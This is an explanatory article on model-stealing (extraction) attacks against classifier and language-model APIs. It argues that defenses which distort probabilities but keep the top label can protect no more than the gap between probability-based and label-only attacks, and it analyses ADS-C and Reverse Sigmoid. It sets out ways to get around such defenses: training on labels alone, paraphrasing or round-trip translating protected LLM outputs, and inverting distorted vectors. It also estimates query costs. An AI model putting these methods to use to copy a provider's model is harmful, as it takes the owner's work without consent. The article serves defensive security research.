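# Why defenses that preserve the top answer are bounded by label-only stealing attacks

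## What a model API returns and how it can be copied

Companies that train machine-learning models often sell access to them without releasing the models themselves. A customer's program sends an input to an application programming interface (API), and the company's server runs the model and returns the answer. The model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, stay on the server, but anyone who collects enough answers can train a second model to give similar ones. Researchers call this model stealing or model extraction. The original is the target model and the copy is the student. Papers also call the target model the victim, oracle or teacher, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the copy a substitute model.

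Many proposed defenses distort part of what the API returns but leave the main answer unchanged. How much this can protect a model depends on what the API returns and what a thief can learn from each part.

### A classifier's answer

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Take one that sorts photographs into cars, garbage trucks and carrots. For a given photograph the network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit: say 5.0 for car, 2.7 for garbage truck and 0.5 for carrot. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of class i, its probability is

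q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. The result here is 0.90 for car, 0.09 for garbage truck and 0.01 for carrot. That list is the probability vector. The class with the highest probability, car, is the top label, which papers also call the argmax or the hard label. Raising T to 2 flattens the vector to about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, but car still comes first.

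An API need not return all of this. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list five levels of access, from the bare label up to the raw logits, and a provider can also round the numbers. For the photograph above, the caller would receive:

| Form of output | What the caller receives |
|---|---|
| Logits | car 5.0, garbage truck 2.7, carrot 0.5 |
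| Full probability vector | car 0.90, garbage truck 0.09, carrot 0.01 |
| Full vector, rounded to one decimal | car 0.9, garbage truck 0.1, carrot 0.0 |
| Top two classes | car 0.90, garbage truck 0.09 |
| Top label with its probability | car 0.90 |
| Top label only | car |

Commercial services have differed widely in how many probabilities they return. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller firm BigML all returned high-precision probabilities along with the label; Amazon gave 16 significant digits. Six years later, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) reported in *How to Steer Your Adversary* that OpenAI's language-model API returned only 2% of the available probabilities and AI21's only 0.03%. They regard such truncation as a rudimentary defense against stealing. It also withholds information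 that honest customers may need. For example, a clinic that wants to pass doubtful scans to a doctor needs to know how sure the classifier was.

### Stealing by query

The basic attack is ordinary supervised training, with the target model doing the work of the human labelers.

The attacker first gathers inputs. These don't need labels, which are the expensive part of most datasets. For a neural network, though, they should look like the inputs the model was built for. In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) queried a classifier of handwritten digits with random noise. The classifier assigned most of the noise to a single class, and the student did no better than guessing.

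The attacker then sends the inputs to the API and stores each answer. The number of calls the attacker can make is the query budget. Money limits this budget, and the supply of realistic inputs or the provider's monitoring may limit it too, though money is often the weakest limit. Lee and colleagues put the price of image classification at roughly $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries, so the 50,000 queries they allowed their attacker would have cost roughly $50 to $500.

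Next comes training. The attacker adjusts the student's parameters until its outputs match the stored answers, usually by minimizing the cross-entropy

H(y, f(x)) = −Σ_k y_k log f(x)_k

in which y is the stored answer for input x and f(x) is the student's own probability vector. If the API returned the full vector, y is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). If it returned only the top label, the attacker writes the answer as (1, 0, 0) and trains on that.

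Finally, the attacker tests the student on inputs held back from training. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the student labels correctly. Agreement, or fidelity, is the share on which the student and the target model give the same top label, right or wrong. When the target mislabels an input, a student that copies the error gains agreement but loses accuracy. An attacker who wants a free substitute for a paid service cares about accuracy. Agreement matters more to one who plans to use the copy to craft inputs that fool the original, because Jagielski and colleagues point out that with higher agreement, more of those inputs fool both models.

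Because training involves chance, even a very well-equipped attacker does not reach 100% agreement with the target model. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained students on a target model's answers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Agreement on test images was 93.4%, and rose only to 93.7% when the student had the same random starting point and the same order of training examples as the target model. A student with 93% agreement on that task is therefore close to the best this kind of attack can produce.

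The training method can matter as much as the number of queries. In another of their experiments, the target model read house numbers from street photographs with 97.4% accuracy. With 250 queries, training on the answers alone produced a student with 79.3% accuracy. A technique called MixMatch, which also learns from images the attacker never sent to the API, reached 95.8% with the same number of queries. Any figure for how many queries it takes to steal a model therefore applies only to a particular attack, and a better attack may need far fewer.

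### Why probabilities teach more than labels

When trained on the target (1, 0, 0), the student does best by assigning all its probability to "car", and it learns nothing about how trucks and carrots compare. With (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), it also learns that the car in this photograph looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot, because it does best by reproducing all three numbers.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, made this point with the same three objects. Their benign aim was to compress a large network into a small one by training the small one on the large one's probabilities, a procedure they named distillation. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors, and a small one trained only on labels made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, softened with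 a temperature of 20.

They then removed every example of the digit 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected one parameter, which they tuned on the test set, the network still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in that set. It had evidently learned to do this from the many other digits in its training data, each of which came with a probability of being a 3.

Model stealing is distillation without the owner's consent, so the thief profits in the same way. The profit is easiest to see in the simplest models. A logistic regression with two classes multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability p:

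p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

This rearranges to log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, so each returned probability gives a linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns w and β, and d + 1 suitable queries recover the model. Tramèr and colleagues did this with 41 queries on average, which would have cost under ten cents on Google's platform at the time. A label shows only which side of the boundary between the classes an input is on, so the attacker has to find the boundary by trial and error. That took about 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many. Regressions with more than two classes took an average of 260 queries with probabilities and 26,000 with labels, 100 times as many.

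Lee and colleagues later cited these results for the general claim that probabilities cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 50 to 100. That estimate is now of historical interest, because it comes from very small models that an attacker can solve almost exactly. Even for those models, it depends on how exact a copy the attacker wants. On the two-class models, 827 label-only queries were enough for over 99% agreement. For small neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 5,410 queries with probabilities to pass 99.9% agreement, and 108,200 with labels to reach 99.2%, or 20 times as many queries for a slightly worse copy. The advantage also varies with the student model and the task. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that small networks reach higher accuracy with probabilities than with labels, and that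 the gain grows as the data become harder to classify.

The attacker also doesn't need every digit of every probability. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did nothing to stop their attack on multiclass regressions. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but the attack still did far better than one that used only labels. Returning only the top few probabilities can be just as ineffective. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier with 1,000 classes, using about 130,000 queries, and scored each student by how often the correct class was among its five best guesses. Their larger student scored 84.8% after training on all 1,000 probabilities and 85.0% after training on the top five.

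### What a language model API returns

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a probability vector over its whole vocabulary, which can contain tens of thousands of tokens or more. The software draws one token at random from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each step is in effect a classification in which the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the temperature T works as before. At a low T, the software draws the most likely token nearly every time, and raising T gives the other tokens more of a chance. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), part of a specification for language model APIs, lets the caller set T between 0 and 2.

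The customer ordinarily gets only the text, while the probability vectors behind it stay on the server. Each token is sampled from those probabilities rather than always being the most likely one, so the text carries some information about them.

Some APIs return token probabilities on request. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns the log probability of each output token and of up to five of the most likely tokens at the same position. *Create a model response*, a reference page for OpenAI's current API, still listed log probabilities as optional output in September 2026.

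Newer models also produce a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. A provider can show the trace, hide it or replace it with a summary. According to its developer guide as of November 2026, OpenAI bills customers for reasoning tokens but does not return their text. Customers receive the final answer and, on request, a summary of the reasoning. Programs can carry the hidden reasoning from one call to the next in encrypted form, but the API drops it if, for instance, the conversation moves to another organization or to a less capable model. OpenAI describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation.

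Stealing a language model follows the same steps as stealing a classifier, with prompts as inputs and text as answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks that use only the returned text. The attacks trained a student, initially a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to copy a Llama model with 70 billion, with a standard budget of 1,000 queries. The simplest attack trains the student to produce the target model's responses to the same prompts. It doesn't use token probabilities, so withholding them does not block it.

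### Defenses that alter the output

Output perturbation means changing an answer before it leaves the server so that a student learns less from it. In Mazeika and colleagues' formulation for classifiers, the provider replaces the true vector y with an altered vector ỹ. The aim is to lower the student's accuracy as much as possible while keeping the total change, Σ_k |ỹ_k − y_k|, below a limit and barely raising the API's own error rate.

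Suppose the provider returns 0.50 for car, 0.05 for garbage truck and 0.45 for carrot instead of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The probabilities change by a large total of 0.88, but the top label is still car, so a customer who reads only the label will notice nothing. A student trained on the whole vector learns that the image is almost as likely to show a carrot as a car. A defense that alters the probability vector but never changes which class comes first is called a label-preserving defense. It is attractive because the service remains exactly as accurate. A similar approach for language models is antidistillation, which changes the model's output so that a student trained on it learns less, sometimes by rewriting the reasoning trace and keeping the final answer.

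Whether altering the output works as a defense depends on what the attacker does with it. The easiest attacker to defend against trains on the altered output as if it were the original. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and changes the attack in response. In tests by Liu and colleagues, for example, adaptive attackers paraphrased the protected responses, or translated them into French and back, before training on them.

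A cruder response is to discard the altered part of the output. A label-only attack trains the student only on top labels. Against a language model, a text-only attack uses the returned text without token probabilities, and an answer-only attack uses the final answers without any reasoning shown. The attacker doesn't need to understand how the defense works, only which part of the output it leaves intact, and that is the part the provider has promised its customers. These attacks therefore limit what a defense can achieve if it leaves the main answer unchanged.

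## The argument and its conditions

A label-preserving defense doesn't change the labels that a label-only attack collects, so the student trained on them is no worse. The defense can therefore remove only the advantage an attacker would gain from seeing the probabilities as well as the labels.

Lee and colleagues noted this limit in 2018 when they proposed a defense of this kind. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, wrote that such defenses have limited effect because the attacker can still use the top prediction. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) makes the same point.

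### The proof

Let f(x) be the clean probability vector for an input x, and let D(x) be the vector that the defended API returns. The defense preserves the label on x if

argmax D(x) = argmax f(x)

where argmax gives the top label. Assume that this holds for every input the attacker sends.

We can compare two runs of any label-only attack, one in which the API returns only labels and one in which it returns defended vectors. In the second run, the attacker replaces each vector with its top label as soon as it arrives.

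1. Both runs start with the same input, because the attacker has not yet seen any answers.
2. Both runs get the same label for it, because argmax D(x) = argmax f(x).
3. If the labels so far are the same, the attack chooses the same next input in both runs, and again gets the same label. By induction, all the inputs and labels match.
4. The attacker trains on identical data in both runs and ends up with the same student.

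The attack may involve randomness, as training usually does. If both runs use the same random numbers, the two students are identical for every draw, so their average accuracy is the same too.

Step 3 extends the proof to attackers who choose each query based on earlier labels, which can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) treats model stealing as a form of active learning, in which the learner picks the examples to label. In the paper's simplest example, the target model assigns −1 to every number below some threshold and +1 to every number above it. An attacker who queries random numbers needs on the order of 1/ε queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reduce the error to ε. An attacker who always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval needs only about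 log₂(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is about ten queries instead of a thousand or more. A label-preserving defense does not stop this search, because the search uses only the labels.

The proof also does not depend on how the defense computes D(x). The distortion can be random or secret, or vary with the caller's earlier queries, without affecting an attacker who uses only the label.

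### The protection ceiling

Write V(output, q) for the expected score of the best student an attacker can train with q queries to an API that returns that output. The score might be accuracy or agreement. The proof shows that

V(defended vectors, q) ≥ V(labels, q)

The right-hand side is the label-only floor. The protection a defense gives is the drop it causes in the best attacker's score, V(probabilities, q) − V(defended vectors, q). It follows that

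protection ≤ V(probabilities, q) − V(labels, q)

The difference on the right is the protection ceiling.

In an invented example with a fixed query budget, a student trained on clean probabilities reaches 80% accuracy, and one trained on top labels reaches 74%. A student trained on the vectors distorted by a label-preserving defense reaches only 50%, so the defense's designers claim 30 points of protection. But an attacker who switches to labels still gets 74%, so the defense provides at most six points.

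The 24 points are the difference between 74% and 50%, so they don't depend on how well the attacker would have done with clean probabilities. One label-only run with the same queries is enough to check such a claim, and a better label-only attack could only reduce the claimed protection further.

The attacker doesn't need to know that a defense is in place. Because the top labels are genuine, the attacker can hold back some of the API's answers as a test set, train one student on the vectors and another on the labels, and keep the one that agrees more often with the held-back labels. This requires some extra computation, but the only extra queries are the ones held back.

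### Blackwell's ordering of experiments

The proof is a special case of an old result in statistics. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one source of information is better than another for every possible purpose. An experiment, in his sense, produces a signal whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world θ. Suppose experiment P produces signal s with probability P(s | θ). Experiment Q is a garbling of P if

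Q(y | θ) = Σ_s γ(y | s) P(s | θ)

for some rule γ that doesn't depend on θ. In other words, anyone who has the signal from P can produce a signal equivalent to Q's by adding noise or dropping detail, without knowing the state.

By Blackwell's theorem, Q is a garbling of P exactly when every decision maker can do at least as well with P as with Q. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) gives a recent statement of the theorem for decision makers who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximize expected utility. Only the easy direction matters here, which is that if Q is a garbling of P, every decision maker can do at least as well with P. Renou and Venel (2024) explain in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems* that someone with the better signal can use it to draw a fictitious copy of the worse one, and then act as if only the copy had arrived.

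The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give an example with two possible states and a signal that points to the true one with probability 3/4. Seeing one such signal is equivalent to seeing two independent ones and forgetting the second. One signal is therefore a garbling of two and can never be worth more than two.

In model stealing, the unknown state is the target model, the signal is the set of answers from the API, and the decision is which student model to build. The top label is a garbling of the defended vector, with argmax as the rule γ, so labels can't be worth more to an attacker than the vectors. The theorem applies even though probability vectors can take infinitely many values, because *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

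This form of the theorem compares fixed experiments, but an attacker can choose each query after seeing the previous answer. Renou and Venel show that comparisons become much harder when decisions influence what the decision maker observes next. The proof above avoids this difficulty because the attacker converts each answer to a label as it arrives.

Blackwell's result also assumes the best possible use of a signal, and ordinary training can be far less effective. A student trained directly on distorted vectors may do worse than one trained only on the labels inside them, even though the vectors contain more information. Label-preserving defenses rely on this difference, but an attacker can avoid it by taking the argmax of each vector and training on the resulting labels.

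### A defense that preserves every label

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) presents a defense that meets the proof's condition exactly. The provider keeps a small stand-in for the attacker's student. For each query, the defense uses the stand-in to estimate whether raising each class's probability would make a student worse. It multiplies these estimates by a strength λ, adds them to the logarithms of the probabilities, and converts the result back into a probability vector. Too large a λ would push another class into first place, so for each input the defense computes the largest λ, up to a chosen maximum, that keeps the top class ahead by a small margin.

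Ullah and Khojasteh prove that this never changes the top label of any input with a unique top class, including inputs unlike the training data. They then attacked classifiers for two standard sets of small photographs, CIFAR-100 with 100 classes and CIFAR-10 with ten, using 50,000 queries each. The students reached these accuracies:

| Student trained on | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended vectors | 47.3% | 81.4% |
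| Defended vectors | 30.0% | 51.8% |
| Top labels only | 47.0% | 81.6% |

The claimed protection is 17.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 points on CIFAR-10. It disappears against the label-only attack, since the small differences between the first and last rows are within the variation between training runs.

Ullah and Khojasteh report the label-only result themselves. They argue that the defense should be judged against attackers who use probabilities, because labels alone give an attacker nothing more than any equally accurate labeling function would. But the attacker they describe has no true labels and is trying to steal just such a function.

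Their experiments also show how easy it is to underestimate the value of probabilities. When they served CIFAR-100 vectors softened with a temperature of 4 but not otherwise distorted, the student's accuracy rose by 4.7 points, to about 52%. An attacker who receives precise, clean probabilities can do the same softening by raising each one to the power 1/4 and rescaling them to sum to 1. This step is reversible, and *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) notes that a reversible change to a signal leaves it equivalent in Blackwell's ordering. An attacker could therefore have gained the extra 4.7 points from the undefended API.

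Against this better attack, the protection ceiling on CIFAR-100 is about five points rather than 0.3. A defense could therefore still provide some real protection, though much less than 17.4 points. On CIFAR-10, softening did not help the student, so there is no sign of a ceiling much above zero.

### What the ceiling leaves open

A defense with a ceiling of six points may give less protection than that, because the distorted vector may still contain usable information besides the label. For example, softening with a known temperature changes every probability and preserves every label, but it gives no protection because the attacker can undo it. How much protection a defense gives, between zero and the ceiling, depends on how much of the distortion an attacker can remove. Ullah and Khojasteh leave a formal analysis of that question for ADS-C to future work.

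A defense can reach the ceiling exactly by returning just the top label. The best attacker then gets V(labels, q) and no more. No label-preserving defense can do better, so the only reason to send a distorted vector is that honest customers get some use out of it.

That is hard to show for ADS-C. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that the distortion does honest customers little harm because they read the label. If so, the provider could send those customers the label alone and get at least as much protection against an adaptive attacker. Customers who do need probabilities, like the clinic that passes doubtful scans to a doctor, would get misleading ones. At the recommended setting on CIFAR-100, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and served vectors, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, averages 0.8 to 0.9. Roughly, the classes the model considered likely keep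 less than half their original probability, on a geometric average. A distorted vector can still mislead an attacker, but only a careless one who trains on it without checking.

The ceiling also depends on the query budget. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a student trained on clean probabilities reached 78% agreement after 4,800 queries, while a student trained on labels needed 19,200 to match it. At the prices they cite, forcing the attacker to switch to labels would raise the cost fourfold, from about $5–$48 to about $19–$192, but would do little to stop an attacker who can afford the extra queries.

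With no queries, the ceiling is zero because the attacker has learned nothing from either labels or probabilities. It can also shrink toward zero at very large query budgets. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes label-only attacks that can copy some small networks so closely that the copy, in theory, computes the same function as the original. Probabilities could not improve such a copy. The attacks still need too many queries and too much computation for networks with many neurons.

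How much these defenses hinder an attacker also depends on the attacker's goal. Unreliable probabilities are a bigger obstacle to reproducing the target model's confidence than to building a working classifier, which requires only the right top labels. Lee and colleagues found that after 19,200 label-only queries, the student's probabilities still differed considerably from the target model's, although most of the top labels agreed. The ceiling on what these defenses can achieve is therefore higher when the score measures how well the probabilities match.

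Extra information can fail to help with a narrower goal. In the example with two signals, someone who only has to guess the state is right three times in four after seeing one signal. A second signal doesn't improve on that, because when the two disagree, both states are equally likely.

### When the bound applies

The most important condition is that the top label stays the same on the inputs the attacker sends. Providers usually check a defense on test data that resemble their customers' inputs, but an attacker may have few such inputs and send different ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi give the example of an attacker who queries a classifier of dog breeds with pictures of cats. Their defense, Adaptive Misinformation, answers familiar-looking inputs correctly and gives wrong answers to the rest. They report that it lowered the accuracy of stolen models by up to 40% and accuracy for honest users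 by less than 0.5%. Because many of the labels the attacker collects are false, this defense can push a stolen model's accuracy below what the undefended API's labels alone would allow. An attacker with realistic inputs would still get mostly true labels.

Unchanged accuracy is also a weaker condition than unchanged labels, because two classifiers can be about equally accurate and still make different mistakes. When Lee and colleagues applied their defense to a CIFAR-10 classifier, its accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%, but the protected classifier gave the same top label as the original on only 85% of test images. If a defense changes some labels, one has to measure the floor with the changed labels. The floor may still be high. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) shows that randomly flipping the labels of a two-class model less than half the time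 still allows exact extraction in principle.

The attacker must also be able to tell which class comes first, and a tie prevents this. Lee and colleagues' formal condition for their defense requires only that no other class overtake the top one, which allows a tie. Rounding can also create ties. A vector of 0.44, 0.42 and 0.14 becomes 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 when rounded to one decimal place, which no longer shows which class was first. ADS-C prevents ties before rounding by keeping the top class at least 5% more probable than any other, or by preserving the original gap where that was already smaller.

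The bound covers only changes to the output. A provider can also reduce q by limiting the number of queries, raising the price or blocking suspicious accounts. These measures can complement a distorted output, because an attacker who needs 19,200 queries instead of 4,800 gives a monitoring system four times as many chances to detect the attack, and queries close to the boundary between two classes may look unusual. Distortion can therefore help more than the bound for a fixed budget implies, but only if the monitoring works.

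Both terms of the ceiling have to describe the same attacker, with the same inputs, computing power, student model and measure of success. Each should also come from the strongest attack available. A weak label-only attack makes the ceiling look too high, while a weak attack on probabilities makes it look too low, as happened with CIFAR-100 before softening.

A provider who wants more protection than the ceiling allows, at the same query budget, has to let some labels change, which risks making the service less accurate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in their work on active learning, similarly suggest that there is "no free lunch" and that preventing theft might require sacrificing accuracy.

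### A second floor: declining to train

The attacker can also ignore the API's answers altogether. Call the student's score before any training on them V₀. Then, for any defense,

V(defended output, q) ≥ V₀

because the attacker can always keep the student as it was. This holds even if the defense changes every label. The same principle appears in decision theory, where *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* defines the value of a signal as the best expected payoff with it minus the best expected payoff without it. That value is never negative, since a decision maker is free to disregard the signal.

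The attacker's option to ignore the defended answers and keep the original student adds nothing to the bound for a label-preserving defense. A label-only attacker can ignore the labels too, so V(labels, q) is already at least V₀. The option matters when a defense also corrupts labels, and when interpreting a claimed result. In another invented example, a student starts at 60% accuracy, would reach 80% by training on clean answers, and falls to 45% after training on defended ones. The claimed protection is 35 points, but the attacker still has the 60% student, so the defense has prevented a gain of at most 20 points. The other 15 points are damage that the attacker can avoid by keeping a copy of the original student.

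For example, Ullah and Khojasteh also tested their distortion without the limit that preserves top labels. At the strongest setting, students scored 0.6% on CIFAR-100 and 6.3% on CIFAR-10, whereas random guessing would score 1% and 10%. Pushing a student below chance gives no further protection, and at that setting the CIFAR-10 service itself was right only 6.0% of the time.

For a classifier trained from scratch, V₀ is no better than chance, so this floor rarely matters. A thief who copies a language model usually starts with a capable one, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Liu and colleagues used as a student. V₀ can then be high, and a low score after training on defended text is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the student's score before that training.

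## Reverse Sigmoid: an early defense that stated its own limit

Kilcher and Hofmann proposed returning slightly wrong probabilities in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2017), and dealt with the label-only attack in a footnote, though Lee and colleagues believed in 2018 that their own study was the first to counter model stealing.

Kilcher and Hofmann wanted to disrupt the student's training. A student learns by following gradients, which show how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Their defense moves each returned probability up or down, by as little as 0.003, in whichever direction makes those gradients larger. The provider can't see the student, so the defense computes the gradients on the target model, which the student is trained to imitate. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the top label stayed the same for about 99.9% of outputs, and the students did only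 slightly better than random guessing.

Those students had started with 150 labeled digits, and most scored above 60% after training on these alone. An attacker could have avoided much of the damage by stopping there. The attacker could also have kept only the top label from each vector. In the footnote, Kilcher and Hofmann concede that a thief can "simply re-binarize" the output, but argue that the switch "can be very costly" because labels teach a student much less effectively. They did not measure how much less effective labels were. The attack they set out to stop, by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, already used only labels.

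### How the formula distorts a vector

Lee and colleagues assumed a student that already copies the target model perfectly, and worked out which change to the probabilities would raise its cross-entropy the most. The answer is to take from the top class and give to the unlikely ones. Taken to the extreme, this would return the same values for every input and tell customers nothing, so they chose a milder version, which they named Reverse Sigmoid:

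ŷ_j = α · ( y_j − β · [ s(γ · s⁻¹(y_j)) − 1/2 ] )

Here y_j is the clean probability of class j and ŷ_j is the returned one. The function s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and s⁻¹(y) = log(y / (1 − y)) is its inverse. β sets the size of the distortion, γ sets its shape, and α rescales the results to sum to 1. The bracketed term is negative when y_j is below one half and positive when above, so the formula raises small probabilities and lowers large ones.

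Take the photograph of the car again, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2 chosen for illustration:

| Class | Clean probability | Before rescaling | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Garbage truck | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Carrot | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The formula adds 0.09 to the truck's probability and 0.17 to the carrot's, which removes the difference between them. As a clean probability rises from zero, the amount added shrinks, at first faster than the probability grows. Their sum, before rescaling, therefore first falls and then rises, and each value in this dip corresponds to two clean probabilities. The curve has a matching hump near 1.

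The distortion is hard to undo because different original vectors can produce the same output. An attacker who knows the formula and receives 0.69, 0.15 and 0.15 can't tell whether the truck or the carrot came second. The original vector could also have been about 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which gives the same rounded result. Lee and colleagues count up to 2^K possible originals for a vector with K classes. That overstates the difficulty, because clean probabilities must sum to 1 and most combinations don't. With unrounded values, an attacker could rule out more.

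The formula also doesn't guarantee that the top label stays the same. It adds the most to the least likely classes, so one of them can become the top label when no class is far ahead. This was mainly a problem on CIFAR-10, where the protected and original models agreed 85% of the time. On the other five datasets, they agreed 99% or 100% of the time.

Customers who use the probabilities lose more than those who use only the top answer. Lee and colleagues describe the returned probabilities as "useful, albeit misleading". On MNIST, the average cosine similarity between the returned and original vectors was 0.41, where 1 means they are identical.

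### The attacks on CIFAR-10

For each dataset, Lee and colleagues searched for the settings that kept the vectors closest to the originals while lowering the student's accuracy by at least 20 points after 19,200 queries. The paper's headline figure, a loss of at least 20%, was therefore partly a target they tuned the defense to meet. They tuned it against an attacker who trains on the distorted vectors as received.

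They then tried four attacks that take the defense into account. The students agreed with the original CIFAR-10 model as follows:

| Student trained on | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Undefended vectors | 0.82 |
| Defended vectors, taken at face value | 0.40 |
| Defended vectors, with the same formula added to the student | 0.10 |
| Defended vectors, with a squared-error loss | 0.18 |
| Vectors partly restored by a trained inversion | 0.22 |
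| Top labels only | 0.78 |

The claimed protection is a drop of 0.42, from 0.82 to 0.40. Against the label-only attack, the drop is 0.04, so about nine-tenths of the claimed protection depended on the attacker trusting the probabilities.

The student trained only on labels matched the original model on 78% of test images. Lee and colleagues list this result among the attacks on the defended model, so it should already include any harm from changed labels. If the defense changed labels as often on the attacker's images as on the test images, about 15% of the student's training labels differed from the original model's.

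The three other defense-aware attacks all did worse than the naive one, which suggests that they were weak, since an attacker who knows the formula can always ignore it and get 0.40. The first attack adds Reverse Sigmoid to the end of the student so that the student's distorted output should match the API's. But where the curve dips, its slope changes sign and training pushes the student the wrong way. The student scored 0.10, the same as random guessing with ten classes. The second attack replaces cross-entropy with squared error, which does not resolve the ambiguity.

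For the third, Lee and colleagues trained a small neural network on 16,670 real pairs to turn distorted vectors back into clean ones. It recovered some of the lost information, but this didn't help the student. Later recovery attacks did much better. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) report one that restored a student trained on bird photographs to the accuracy it would have reached without the defense.

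Lee and colleagues expected the label-only result and were open about it. They write that "using only labels is a lower bound of the best attack", and they said they aimed to eliminate every better attack and force the attacker back to using labels alone. They also call this a "degenerate attack", even though it was the most successful one they tried against the defense.

On the other datasets, the reported gap can overstate the damage to a naive attacker. For CIFAR-100, the paper reports a gap of 0.98 between the protected model's agreement with the original (1.00) and the student's (0.02). But the student reached only 0.48 without the defense, so the defense lowered its agreement by 0.46, and a label-only attack might have reversed most of that drop.

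Cruder methods can also easily mislead a naive attacker. Random noise that preserved the order of the classes, and therefore the top label, lowered agreement on CIFAR-10 to 0.46, almost as far as Reverse Sigmoid did. But the same noise had no effect on students of Fashion-MNIST, while Reverse Sigmoid lowered their agreement from 0.95 to 0.70. Lee and colleagues reasonably preferred Reverse Sigmoid, which was more predictable.

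Later descriptions of Reverse Sigmoid do not always include the caveat about labels. In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues list it among methods that "offer strong protection against extraction attacks". On CIFAR-10, that is true only against attackers who keep using the probabilities.

### Four times or 64 times as many queries

Lee and colleagues argue that the defense is useful because attackers who fall back on labels need more queries to train a good student, even though they eventually succeed. On CIFAR-10, the number of queries rises fourfold, from 4,800 to 19,200, as described earlier. On MNIST, a student trained on probabilities reached 97% agreement with 300 samples, while one trained on labels reached 96% with 19,200. The paper's claim of "up to 64 times more queries" comes from this comparison.

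The factor of 64 on MNIST is strictly a ratio of images, because the experiment varied the number of digit images the attacker held and kept the budget fixed at 50,000 queries. The label-only student was also still a point behind in agreement, so the ratio at equal agreement would be higher. The paper's conclusion describes 64 as the slowdown "in the worst case when the attacker knows the defense", but the worse of the two cases for the provider is the factor of four on CIFAR-10.

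What matters to a thief is the bill. Suppose the attack needs q queries with clean probabilities, each query costs c, and the defense multiplies the number of queries by m. If queries are the only expense, the defense changes the decision of a thief who values the copy at B only when

q·c < B < m·q·c

The defense deters only attackers who value the copy at more than the undefended attack costs but less than the defended attack costs. For CIFAR-10, that range is $48 to $192, even at $10 per 1,000 queries, the highest price Lee and colleagues cite. Anyone to whom the copy is worth $200 will still go ahead. The defended MNIST attack also ends at 19,200 queries, so it costs the same $192. The defense multiplies the cost by more for MNIST only because the undefended attack costs at most $3.

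Prices at large providers were near the bottom of that range. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) lists $1,300 per million queries for Amazon's image recognition service and $1,500 for Google's. At those rates, 19,200 labels would cost $25 to $29.

A real service can be nearly as cheap to copy. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, made a reasonable copy of a commercial image analysis API for as little as $30. The table applies both multipliers to their attack and to three others, at $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries where the source gives a number of queries instead of a cost:

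| Attack using probabilities or logits | Undefended cost | Four times | 64 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 300 queries | $0.30–$3 | $1.20–$12 | $19–$192 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,800 queries | $5–$48 | $19–$192 | $307–$3,072 |
| Commercial image API | $30 | $120 | $1,920 |
| CIFAR-10 without real images, 20 million queries | $20,000–$200,000 | $80,000–$800,000 | $1.3–$12.8 million |

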